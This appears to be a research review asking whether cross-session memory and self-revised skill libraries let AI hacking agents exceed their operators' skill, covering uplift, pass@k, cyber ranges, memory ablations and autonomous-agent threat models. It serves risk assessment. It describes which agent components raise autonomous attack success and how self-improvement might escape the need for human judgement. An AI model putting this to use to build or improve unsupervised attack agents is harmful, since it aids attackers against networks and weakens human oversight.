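# Does memory across sessions decide how far AI agents can go in cyberattacks beyond their operator's skill?

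## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task in many steps and uses other software to do it. Security professionals use agents to look for weaknesses in computer systems, and criminals and state-backed groups use them in attacks. The harm depends partly on whether agents enable more people to attack. The number of dangerous attackers grows if agents supply the knowledge needed to break into networks, but stays roughly the same if they only speed up people who already have it. One hypothesis is that an agent that loses everything at the end of each session and cannot improve its own tools gives an attacker little more than the attacker's own skill allows, and that persistent memory removes this limit.

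Suppose two operators, the people who direct an AI agent, use the same agent for a long series of jobs. One has tested the security of company networks for ten years, and the other has never done it. If the agent's memory is cleared after every session, the experienced operator can see why a session failed and start the next one with a better instruction. The novice can't tell whether a failed attempt nearly worked or had no chance of working, and starts again from much the same place. If the agent instead keeps its notes and working procedures, every session starts with them, whoever the operator is. The question is whether the novice then catches up.

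Researchers call the difference between what an operator achieves with and without AI *uplift*. The hypothesis makes two claims about uplift, and either could be true without the other. The first is that an agent without memory adds little to what a novice or an expert could do alone. The second is that memory helps the novice more than the expert. If memory instead helped both equally, agents with memory would be more dangerous, but the operator's skill would matter as much as before.

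### The model, the scaffold and the context window

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets through training. Anthropic's lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls the knowledge stored in the weights "parametric memory". Everything else the model can draw on has to be in its context window, the text available to it while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to working memory. In Anthropic's flagship models, the window holds up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

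A model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies instructions, runs the commands the model writes, puts the results back into the context window and starts the next step. Model and scaffold together make the agent. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the working loop as two equations, given here in slightly simplified notation:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ; θ)

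Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x, such as the output of a command, and chooses an action a. The function π describes how the model chooses, θ stands for the model's weights, g for its goals, and R for the operation that reads from the memory M. After the action, the operation U updates the memory using the environment's feedback o and any success signal r.

With fixed weights, whatever the agent has learned by step t is stored in M, because neither equation changes the weights θ. When the session ends and the scaffold discards M, the next session starts with the same θ and an empty memory. It may go differently, because models usually choose their words partly at random, but the earlier session has not made it more likely to go well. Somebody could retrain the model on records of past sessions, and Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments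 for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, count retraining among the changes an attacker can make. But this too requires somebody to have saved those records outside the model.

A session is one continuous run of an agent, and it ends when the agent's working context is cleared. Filling the context window need not end the session, because many products respond to a nearly full window with compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and the summary replaces the original text. Each summary loses some detail. In Du's example, an instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive one summary but be gone by the third. An agent can therefore forget within a session as well as between sessions.

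### Four things called memory

In writing about agents, "memory" means at least four things, and the hypothesis concerns some more than others. Du's example of an assistant that debugs a large program over a week of sessions helps to tell them apart.

*Within-task state* is the record an agent keeps of a single task while working on it, such as which files it has read and which fixes it has tried. This record usually disappears when the session ends. Cross-session memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can use in a later one. Within-task state becomes cross-session memory if the scaffold saves it to disk so that a later session can continue the task, though it still concerns only that task.

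Much of the security literature uses "memory" to mean within-task state. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews agents built for penetration testing, an authorised simulated attack on a computer system, and classifies their memory designs by how they compress and organise their records. It names memory management as a key factor in performance, but this finding concerns how well an agent keeps track of its current task and leaves open whether the agent benefits from remembering earlier sessions.

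*Stored facts* are statements that apply beyond the occasion when the agent learned them. The debugging assistant might record that the test suite needs a local database. In Du's example, a user corrects the format of a date on three separate days, and the agent combines the corrections into one stored fact, that this user puts the day before the month.

*Stored experience* is a record of what the agent tried and how it turned out, such as a note that Friday's fix crashed the build. Without it, Du's assistant tries the same fix again on Monday. The boundary between stored experience and stored facts is not settled. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) puts raw logs of past interactions under "factual memory" and reserves "experiential memory" for summaries that guide later reasoning. The distinction makes little difference for the two operators, since both logs and summaries give a later session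 an account of an earlier attempt, though summaries have the advantage of being short enough to use.

The fourth kind is a *skill library*, a stored set of reusable instructions or programs that the agent can load when a task needs them. The debugging assistant might keep a tested procedure for releasing a new version of the program. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, compares such procedures to the practised routines that distinguish human experts from novices. An agent without them has to work out each procedure afresh within a limited context window. This analogy suggests that a skill library is the part of memory most likely to substitute for an operator's training, but it does not show that the substitution happens.

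These kinds roughly match an older division of agent memory, which *Learning by Doing* (2026) credits to a 2023 paper by Sumers and colleagues. Within-task state corresponds to working memory, stored facts to semantic memory, stored experience to episodic memory, and skills to procedural memory. In practice, researchers use the terms more loosely. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counts six things that researchers call a "skill", including program code, written lessons, packaged folders of instructions and small trained additions to a model's weights.

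Li also distinguishes fixed skill libraries from "dynamic" ones, whose contents change as the agent gathers evidence. This matters for the hypothesis because a fixed library carries over between sessions, but the agent learns nothing by loading it. *Toolkit revision* is the stronger case, in which an agent changes its own instructions, tools or skill library in response to earlier results. People can also share skills. *Learning by Doing* mentions a shared format, Agent Skills, that defines how an agent's software finds and loads a skill package. If a novice loaded a library written by an expert, the novice would do better, but the skill would have come from the expert, and the agent would have learned nothing.

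Stored facts, stored experience and skill libraries can all cross a session boundary if the scaffold saves them and a later session reads them back. Stored material affects what the model does only after it enters the context window. Du warns that outdated or false recall can be worse than none, and that one bad entry can spoil many later steps. Researchers test what a store contributes with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures how much the result changes.

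Ordinary products now include several of these stores. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, as of November 2026, every session begins with a fresh context window and two mechanisms carry knowledge between sessions. One is a file of instructions that the user writes. The other, "auto memory", consists of notes that the model writes for itself, and it is on by default in sessions on the user's own machine. Anthropic says the instructions, the notes and short descriptions of the available skills load before the user types anything. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar feature that lets its coding agent, Codex, retain preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls. As of May 2026, users had to switch it on.

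For at least some popular tools, an agent therefore lacks cross-session memory only if someone sets it up that way. The default memory is modest, though. Claude Code's notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections, current projects and where to find outside information. They leave out whatever the model can work out again from the code, including debugging fixes, which the documentation gives as an example. This is closer to a file of stored facts than to a record of past attempts, and much more limited than an agent rebuilding its own tools.

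### Practice targets

Evaluators mostly test AI agents' ability to carry out attacks on targets built for testing. The simplest of these tests is the capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, which comes from security training and competitions. The agent receives a description of the task, often with some files, and must find and submit a hidden string, the flag. Scoring is easy because the flag is either right or wrong. Difficulty varies widely. Among the collections Wei and colleagues used, InterCode CTF draws its 100 tasks from a contest for high-school students, while Cybench has 40 tasks from four competitions.

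A simulated network, or cyber range, comes closer to a real target. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, describes an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems and applications, connected to a simulated internet. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the ranges of the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that a range can measure effects other than the discovery of a hidden string, and that its layout forces an agent to reason about how machines connect. One of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from the first survey to complete takeover. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Within-task state matters in a task this long, but cross-session memory can matter only if the agent faces the same range, or a similar one, again.

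In a *stateful environment*, the target cannot be reset, so each failed attempt changes what follows. Wei and colleagues give the example of a login page that locks an account after several wrong attempts. In a resettable environment, the agent can return to the starting point any number of times or work on identical copies, as when it studies a program stored on its own machine. An operator can therefore make up for an agent's poor memory by running it many times. This works much less well against a live network, where defenders may notice the first failure, so what the agent already knows and can do before its first attempt matters more. Cyber ranges fall between the two because actions have lasting effects during a run, but the evaluator can restore the whole network before the next one.

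### Counting success over repeated attempts

Because a model's output varies from run to run, a single attempt is a poor measure of what it can do. Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. More attempts are one form of *elicitation*, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the best performance a model can give; better tools and clearer instructions are others. Wei and colleagues, following Chen and colleagues (2021), run each task n times, count the c runs that succeed, and calculate

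pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible choices of k runs that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success, and the average over all tasks gives the score for a benchmark.

If an agent succeeds in c = 3 of n = 12 runs, the number Wei and colleagues used by default, a single attempt has an estimated 3/12, or 0.25, chance of success. There are C(12, 4) = 495 ways to choose k = 4 runs, and C(9, 4) = 126 of them contain no success. So pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75. Four attempts roughly triple the chance of at least one success, although the agent is no better at the fourth attempt than at the first.

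The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, with the same chance of success each time. Wei and colleagues ensure this for plain repeated attempts by clearing the agent's memory before each one. The order of the results does not affect pass@k. An agent that keeps its memory might fail nine times, work out what it was doing wrong, and succeed on the last three runs. Its pass@4 would also be about 0.75, but its first four attempts all failed, and after the twelfth it would probably succeed nearly every time. Reporting pass@k alone does not show this difference, which is what the hypothesis is about. On a stateful target, the assumption fails even for an agent without memory because the first attempt changes the conditions for the second, so Wei and colleagues set k to 1 there.

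## The argument that memory marks a threshold, and the replies to it

The hypothesis is easier to test as three separate claims:

1. The ceiling claim: if an agent keeps nothing between sessions, the operator's own skill limits what operator and agent can achieve together.
2. The growth claim: if an agent has cross-session memory and revises its toolkit, it becomes more capable from one job to the next, even though the operator learns nothing.
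3. The boundary claim: this change is sharp enough for a laboratory or a regulator to use it as a line between lower and higher risk.

Evidence for or against one of these claims can leave the others open. If an agent without memory already enables a novice to break into a company network, the ceiling claim is false, but the agent might still get better with memory. If memory added one percentage point to the success rate with every job, that would confirm the growth claim without giving a regulator any obvious place to draw a line.

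No author seems to have argued for all three claims together, though several have argued for something close to one of them, usually when discussing something other than memory.

### Who has argued for what

Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, comes closest to the ceiling claim. In August 2026 it published an analysis of logs left behind by malicious users of AI tools, and concluded that an operator's skill largely determines how much AI helps. Unskilled operators got malicious programs that technically worked, but they could do little to improve them. Talos does not attribute this to missing memory, and at least one of the operators it studied had written standing instructions that carried over from session to session.

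Wei and colleagues come closest to the growth claim. They argue that their methods for improving an agent could help less sophisticated attackers because they "rely on self-improvement, not expert knowledge". Their idea of self-improvement is broader than memory, since it includes rerunning the same agent and retraining the model's weights. Red Sky Alliance's trade article *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* does mention memory. It argues that a capable model with tools, memory, permissions and a goal starts to take over work that the operator, the tools and the malicious code used to share. But memory is only one item in that list, and the article does not compare such an agent with one without memory.

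Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of accounts that Anthropic banned, write that the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk actors is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". They disagree with Talos about the importance of skill. By orchestration they mean a scaffold that lets the model link the stages of an attack by itself. A scaffold can do that within one session and keep nothing afterwards, so their claim is not about memory across sessions.

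The other statement comes from the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which says that persistence "changes the risk calculus fundamentally". It warns that a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads to other agents, whereas a mistake made during a single run disappears when the run ends. That endangers anyone who relies on the library, including attackers. The survey also says that limited self-refinement "starts shading into" open-ended self-modification when an agent revises scaffolds and skills, which suggests a gradual change rather than a sharp one.

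### The case for the hypothesis

Real operations last much longer than a typical session. Ee, Rosen and colleagues, in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (March 2026), cite an average of about four days between an attacker's first access to a network and the release of ransomware, and give examples of espionage campaigns that ran for many months. An agent that loses its record after each session has to survey the network again, or somebody has to brief it. An expert can brief it from the raw output of the last session, but a novice may not know which parts matter. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) identifies planning errors and loss of context as the main ways offensive agents fail, and finds that their designers concentrate on retaining context.

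The need for continuity supports something like the ceiling claim, but not the growth claim. To continue an operation, an agent needs only that operation's within-task state, saved to disk. It could keep a perfect record of one network for a year without getting any better at attacking others.

A better argument for growth is that someone has to turn failures into better tools. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in attack and defence, older security automation mostly ran fixed workflows, and people updated its rules by hand. Agents revise their actions as results come in, and the survey argues that this lowers the skill an attacker needs. But if those revisions are lost when the session ends, a person still has to do the updating.

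In one of Talos's cases, an experienced bulk-mail operator with limited programming skill had a model do almost all the development of a mailing platform over five recorded sessions. The model spent much of that time fixing faults that its own earlier changes had introduced, and at one point the operator asked it to reconstruct who had changed what and when. A good record of past changes would have helped answer that question, but it would not have made the changes any better.

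The most developed argument is that agents doing security work can often check their own results. An agent can improve itself only if it can tell whether a change helped, and in many fields that takes an expert's judgement. Wei and colleagues argue that security work often has a "strong verifier", a dependable signal that an attempt succeeded. For example, if an agent deciphers a message or obtains restricted data, its method worked. It can make many attempts, keep those that succeed, and base its next version on them, without anyone grading the results. This would remove the novice's main handicap, which is being unable to judge how well an attempt went.

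Wei and colleagues add two conditions. First, attackers need a reason to pay for all those attempts, and ransomware alone gives them one, earning them an estimated billion dollars or more a year. Second, the attempts have to be repeatable. They are not repeatable in a stateful environment, so attackers there have to improve the agent on practice material and then try the real attack once.

Wei and colleagues therefore separate computing time spent during an attack, which mainly helps with the task at hand, from computing time spent beforehand, which tends to produce skills that transfer to other tasks. The growth claim depends on transferable skills, which an agent can use later only if they are stored. Such preparation is comparatively expensive, however, because attackers have to collect practice tasks and test each new version of the agent on them. In the paper's experiments, less than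 $36 of computing raised an agent's success rate by more than 40% relative to its starting point, but Wei and colleagues conclude that on small budgets the main risk comes from changes made during an attack, which usually work only against targets that can be reset.

The verifier is less helpful in a long attack. In Wei and colleagues' formal model, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it solves the task and 0 otherwise, so it cannot tell from a failure which step went wrong. If an attack has 32 steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.9³², or about 3%. An agent that learns only from complete successes would need about 29 runs on average to get its first. Signals along the way, such as access to another machine, shorten the wait. But an intruder often cannot tell whether the defenders have noticed, and Ee and colleagues remark that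 the judgement needed to avoid getting caught is much harder to benchmark than speed. An agent that learned only from the available signals might therefore get better at breaking in without learning to stay hidden.

Memory may matter less when the target's responses quickly show an agent what works. In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko and Islam (2026) reanalysed 180 runs of an agent on CTF tasks, with stored guidance ranging from almost none to a comprehensive set of skills. These extremes differed by only 8.9 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.71), whereas skills reportedly add 16.2 points on average across other fields. They argue that the difference comes from how much feedback the environment provides.

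Their result is weaker evidence against a benefit from memory than it first appears. If the runs were divided evenly among the four levels of guidance, each level had 45. With success rates near one half, the margin of error on the difference between two levels is about 20 percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with both no benefit and the 16-point benefit found elsewhere. The agents were also given ready-made skills, so the experiment does not test whether an agent improves by revising them.

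### Objections and replies

One objection to the ceiling claim is that the model's weights may already hold more skill than the operator has, before the agent remembers anything. The blog post *Two Dudes and a GPU* makes this point about attackers in general, arguing that the capability behind a sophisticated attack still exists but is "no longer entirely resident in the operator".

This argument had a good answer in late 2025. Irregular, a company that tests models' security abilities, judged in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that models could give useful tactical help with a suitable scaffold and human assistance, but lacked the robustness and strategic coherence for fully autonomous campaigns, so an operator still had to supply the strategy.

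That answer is now much weaker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models named in the title compromised it in every completed run, without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Even the first attempt succeeded, so the result cannot have depended on lessons from earlier attempts at the range. Thesis9 also cautions that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

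A defender of the ceiling claim can reply that an evaluator supplies much of what an operator normally has to provide, including the target and the goal. Real operators also have to notice when the model's output is wrong, and Talos found that unskilled operators got poor results even with current AI tools. This reply is fair, but it supports only the weaker claim that skill still matters. When a model can complete a task alone, the limit is the higher of the operator's skill and the model's, which for a novice is now often the model's.

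A second objection is that operators can carry notes between sessions themselves. Talos describes a credential-theft operation whose operator had written a persistent instruction file for the AI, containing his preferences and working conventions. Talos rated him a novice-to-intermediate software developer, so writing such a file doesn't take great expertise. Agents that start every session with no information from earlier ones, like the agent in the hypothesis, may be rare outside the laboratory.

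The reply is that a novice who misreads a failure will write down the wrong lesson. But the novice can ask the agent to summarise the session before it ends, then paste the summary into the next one. The agent then has cross-session memory by any reasonable definition, even though the novice supplies it by hand. Memory may still be important, but it is so easy to supply that leaving it out of a product offers little protection, which is a problem mainly for the claim that memory marks a threshold.

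Long contexts raise a related problem, because an agent might learn a great deal within a single session. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI describes runs on its cyber ranges that used up to 100 million tokens, and expects that performance would still improve beyond that, especially for recent models. If an operator kept one session open through ten jobs, the agent could use what it learned from the first nine on the tenth without any memory across sessions.

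Sessions still differ from stores in important ways. Compaction loses detail as a session grows, and a mistake early in the context can affect everything after it. A skill library keeps its exact wording, and any number of agents can load it at once. Even so, the objection is right that the number of sessions is a poor measure of what an agent remembers. An experiment on memory has to control directly how much of its earlier experience the agent can still use when the next job begins.

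The last objection is that memory helps, but new models help more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on several sets of tasks. One set, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware without planted weaknesses.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
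| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | none solved | none solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The contrast was complete on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. A jump in performance does not always require a new model, either. AISI found that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

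AISI's time horizons allow a rough comparison between memory and model progress. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need for them. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, memory that let a model complete tasks g times as long would equal 4.7 × log₂ g months of model progress. Doubling the length would equal 4.7 months, and a 50% increase less than three. AISI adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the trend. At that faster pace, the same gains from memory would equal even fewer months.

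Memory still matters even if better models add more to what an attacker can do. An attacker can use both together, and a better model may also write better notes and tools. Memory may matter most to attackers who cannot get the newest models because developers restrict access to them. These attackers can still add memory to an older model or to one whose weights are public. The objection is therefore compatible with the claim that memory helps an attacker's abilities grow. But it makes the claim that memory marks a threshold hard to defend, since a threshold based on memory could miss the larger effect of better models.

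### Where existing definitions draw the line

Most thresholds for dangerous cyber capability are based on autonomy. As OpenAI explained in August 2026, a model reaches its "Critical" level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on such targets when given only a high-level goal. Neither criterion mentions memory, and a model could in principle meet both and forget everything afterwards. OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was then unreleased.

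The most detailed definition comes from Ee and colleagues, who describe a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) as an AI system that can conduct and sustain complete cyber operations without human supervision, at or above the level of sophisticated criminal groups. A HACCA has to reach at least the third level of a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Ee and colleagues equate that level with ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. The lowest level is an amateur with $1,000 and several days.

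The definition requires two sets of abilities. Operational capabilities let the system establish, maintain and expand an operation, including the computing it runs on. Offensive capabilities let it carry out attacks in many stages against well-defended networks over weeks or longer. Cross-session memory is not a separate requirement, although a system probably could not sustain an operation for months without some form of it. Ee and colleagues also list managing state, long-term planning and recovering from errors among the things that the systems of early 2026 did badly.

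Learning has a more definite role, since "adaptation and capability improvement" is one of five functions that a HACCA or its operators have to perform. Ee and colleagues consider it most relevant to systems that run without sustained human oversight, because nobody else can update them. When people direct the system, they can improve it through ordinary development.

This seems to make learning less important when an agent has an operator, which is the case the hypothesis concerns. But a development process needs developers, which a state agency has and a novice working alone does not, so the novice would gain the most from an agent that improved itself. Ee and colleagues expect less capable groups to gain in a different way, as costs fall and the components of HACCAs spread. A mid-level criminal group might then acquire skills that only an elite intelligence unit once had. In that scenario,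 the group obtains a system that is already capable and does not have to learn while in use.

Their forecast also depends on models, not memory. Their rough target is a system that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human a month, or about 192 hours of work. They start from 6 hours 34 minutes for software tasks in December 2025 and, with a doubling every seven months, reach the target at the end of 2028. They start from 1 hour 20 minutes for cyber tasks in mid-2025 and, with a doubling every eight months, reach it in the second quarter of 2030. They call this a suggestive sketch and warn that a 50% success rate may be far too low, because some steps in a real attack allow only one try.

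AISI's later estimate supersedes the slower of these trends, shortening the doubling time from eight months to 4.7. The cyber calculation requires about 7.2 doublings, which would now take 34 months and end in the spring of 2028, if the trend at 80% reliability also held at 50%. Neither calculation includes what an agent retains from one task to the next. If memory adds much on top of model progress, both dates are too late.

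### What would count against each claim

The ceiling claim would fail if novices achieved far more with an agent that forgot everything after each session than they could alone. It would fail most clearly if they outperformed experts who worked without AI. To test this, the evaluator would have to stop any notes, including the novices' own, from passing between sessions and let the novices direct the agent without expert help.

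A test of the growth claim would use a long series of different targets and keep the same model and operator throughout. The claim would be wrong for that kind of work if an agent that kept its memory and revised its tools did no better on the later targets than an agent with equal computing whose memory the evaluator cleared before each target. Better results on targets the agent had already seen would not support the claim, since the agent might only be remembering the answers. Gains that disappeared once the operator could no longer correct the agent's notes would not support it either, because the operator would have been doing the learning.

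Comparing generations of models would help test the claim that memory marks a threshold. If GPT-5.6 Sol with a year of accumulated memory still did worse than GPT-6 Astra with none, a rule based on memory would put the weaker system in the higher risk class. A smooth rise in success as an agent stored more would also count against the claim, because any threshold on that curve would be arbitrary.

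## Experiments that remove memory from security agents

Several teams have removed memory from agents that find and exploit security flaws, and most found that memory helps. But they usually removed the agent's record of its current task. Only one experiment removed lessons from earlier tasks, and it comes closest to testing the growth claim directly.

### The record of a single task

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins by analyzing the logs of 200 failed attempts by five older agents. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or some piece of knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but still failed, for example by committing too early to one approach. The most common failure in this second group, at 18% of all the logs, was forgetting information, such as a password found early on,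 by the time it was needed.

Their own agent, PentestGPT v2, adds tools, a planner and a memory to a language model. The planner estimates the difficulty of each line of attack. The memory is a database outside the context window that lists the machines, services, passwords and weaknesses found so far. Before each step, the scaffold copies only the entries relevant to that step into the context window. Since the database describes the current target, it is within-task state.

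Deng and colleagues started with a plain agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and added the parts one at a time. They tested each version on the 104 web-security exercises in XBOW, 13 separate practice machines, and a practice network of five computers.

| Version of the agent | XBOW | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | Networked computers taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
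| With tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tools and planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With tools, planner and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Because memory was added last, the bottom two rows show what the complete agent would lose without it: about eight XBOW exercises, one practice machine and one networked computer. The figures for tools are harder to interpret because they show only what tools add to an agent with neither planner nor memory. Tools brought the largest gain on XBOW, 14 points, but none on the network, where an attack takes five to ten steps rather than the one to three that most XBOW exercises take. But a tool for using passwords may be of little use until the agent can remember passwords, so tools might have shown a gain on the network if the parts had been added in a different order.

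The XBOW gain from memory is probably not due to chance, because the complete agent's score had a standard deviation of only 2.4 points across three trials. The network result is weaker evidence because it is a difference of only one computer on one network, although the complete agent took over the same four computers in every trial.

The XBOW gain is less clearly due to remembering. A typical exercise took the agent 12 calls to the model and about three minutes, so it had little chance to forget anything. The extra exercises it solved may have been unusually long, or the gain may have come from the memory's other function, keeping irrelevant material out of the context window. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of such material by giving three older models 50 instructions, each preceded by varying amounts of realistic output from earlier work. The models followed more than 90% of the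 instructions correctly until their context windows were 40% full. Accuracy then fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80%.

An earlier experiment found a much larger effect in a weaker model. In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their agent TermiAgent on 230 practice hosts. Each host ran one vulnerable program, and most also ran one to seven harmless ones. The agent received only a range of network addresses and had five attempts to take control of each host. With Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model with public weights, it succeeded at least once on 118 hosts.

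TermiAgent organises its record of a task as a tree and shows the model only the branch that leads to its current position. When Mai and colleagues put the whole record into the context window instead, the agent's successes fell from 118 to 39. Nearly 20 of the 79 lost successes were on hosts with eight programs, the most cluttered in the test.

The model in this experiment did worse with more information than it had before. The result therefore shows that selecting from a record is useful during a task, but it does not show whether the record is useful after the task ends.

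Both experiments may also overstate what a current agent would lose without memory. Deng and colleagues ran the five older systems on XBOW, where they scored 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with the newer GPT-5. Even the worst system with GPT-5 beat the best with GPT-4o, and the gap between systems narrowed from 12 points to 9. Deng and colleagues argue that many designs, such as summaries that save space in the context window, made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. They expect a record outside the context window to remain useful, but their ablation used GPT-5.2, which is several versions behind the models that completed AISI's Zero Energy range.

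### Lessons carried from one task to the next

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes cooperating agents that examine a program's source code, look for a security flaw, and prove that it is real by exploiting it in an isolated copy. After a task, a model reads the record and writes down lessons about the type of flaw, the strategies that worked or led nowhere, and the actions that succeeded or failed. The lessons are cross-session memory because the agents can search them on later tasks. Each search returns the three most similar entries. Most of the lessons are stored experience, though the reusable commands among them resemble a skill library.

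In tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, He and colleagues removed one component at a time from the full system. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, while BountyBench and CyberGym use flaws in real software.

| Benchmark | Complete system | Without long-term memory | Without execution feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 59.1% | 50.0% | 17.5% |
| BountyBench, exploiting flaws | 60.0% | 40.0% | 12.5% |
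| BountyBench, detecting flaws | 12.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| CyberGym | 31.5% | 22.6% | 14.3% |

Execution feedback lets agents run their commands and see the results. Removing it reduced performance more than removing memory did on every benchmark, and more than four times as much on Cybench. An agent that forgets everything between sessions still has this feedback within each session. The two losses overlap, because a system that never runs anything has no real outcomes to learn from.

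This fits Chacko and Islam's argument that feedback from the target can replace much of an agent's stored guidance. But it cannot replace all of it, since the version without memory had full feedback and still scored between 8.9 and 20 points lower on the tasks that required exploiting a flaw.

Some of these differences depend on few tasks. The BountyBench percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with a set of 40 tasks. If so, the agents exploited 24 flaws with memory and 16 without it. In detection, the difference would be five flaws against three, which is too small to mean much. CyberGym has far more tasks, so its 8.9-point loss is the most dependable figure in the table.

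Comparing He and colleagues' system with other agents running on the same model helps show how much of its success came from memory. On Cybench, the best of the other agents solved 31.8% of the tasks, so the system kept two-thirds of its lead without memory. On BountyBench's exploitation tasks, it lost its entire lead, solving 40.0% without memory while OpenHands, a general coding agent, solved 42.5%.

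The same paper provides some evidence against the objection that new models help more than memory does. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer Gemini 3 Pro raised the complete system's score by 4.6 points on Cybench, 5 on BountyBench's exploitation tasks and 5.8 on CyberGym. Memory added more on all three. However, the newer model helped OpenHands more on Cybench, adding 13.7 points. The step between these two models was also small compared with the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

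The ablation does not show how much of the benefit came from learning. By default, the store starts with entries that He and colleagues compiled from security databases and the experience of human experts. To separate this head start from what the agents learned, they ran the CyberGym tasks in sequence under four settings:

- no memory;
- a fixed memory, which held the expert entries and never changed;
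- a memory that started empty and grew with each task;
- a memory that started with the expert entries and grew.

He and colleagues plotted the success rate over a moving window of 100 tasks. The expert entries helped from the start, even when the agents could add nothing to them. But the agents with a fixed memory or none soon levelled off, while both groups with growing memories kept improving. The agents that started with expert entries and could add to them did best, though those that started with an empty memory gradually narrowed the gap.

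The memory that started empty is the most relevant to the hypothesis because no expert put anything into it, so any improvement had to come from the agents' own attempts. The agents without memory, which could not learn, serve as a control. If the later tasks had been easier, their success rate would also have kept rising, but it levelled off. Learning is therefore the most likely explanation for the difference.

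Only differences that last over many tasks are informative in these curves. At a success rate of about 30%, an average over 100 tasks has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, which is as large as the whole effect of memory on this benchmark.

The experiment is also not a clean test of the growth claim. Some later tasks may have involved programs the agents had already studied, and the agents with growing memories used somewhat more computing because writing the lessons took extra calls to a model.

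The conditions were also unusually good for learning. The agents could read the target's source code and had up to 20 rounds of planning and execution to exploit a flaw in an isolated copy that nobody was defending. Wei and colleagues expect self-improvement to work under similar conditions, which an intruder in a company's network rarely has.

### Libraries that other people wrote

TermiAgent also comes with a large, fixed library of ready-made attack programs for publicly known flaws. Without the programs that Mai and colleagues had adapted from public sources, the agent took over 83 hosts instead of 118. The library suited these targets well because every host had a documented flaw from the previous ten years.

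The result also counts against the ceiling claim, at least for old and well-documented flaws. TermiAgent's operator supplies only a range of addresses, so a novice should get much the same result as an expert. However, no novice took part, and nobody was defending the hosts.

Other libraries did less well. Peng and colleagues removed the external knowledge bases from six agents, all running on the same DeepSeek model, and four of them scored higher without them. The largest change was a rise from 42 to 57 points, and one of the strongest agents rose from 83 to 90. The agent that benefited most from its knowledge base gained only six points. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since an agent's score varies from run to run. But in the logs, agents retrieved material that did not fit the target and then followed false leads, which may explain the harm.

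According to Peng and colleagues, knowledge bases helped reliably only when they contained tested attack code for a specific known flaw, which TermiAgent's library provides. General reference documents did little for He and colleagues' system. Removing those about common types of flaw lowered its CyberGym score by 1.3 points. The tools that Deng and colleagues added included written procedures for common attacks. Those tools helped with short exercises but did not, on their own, help with the network.

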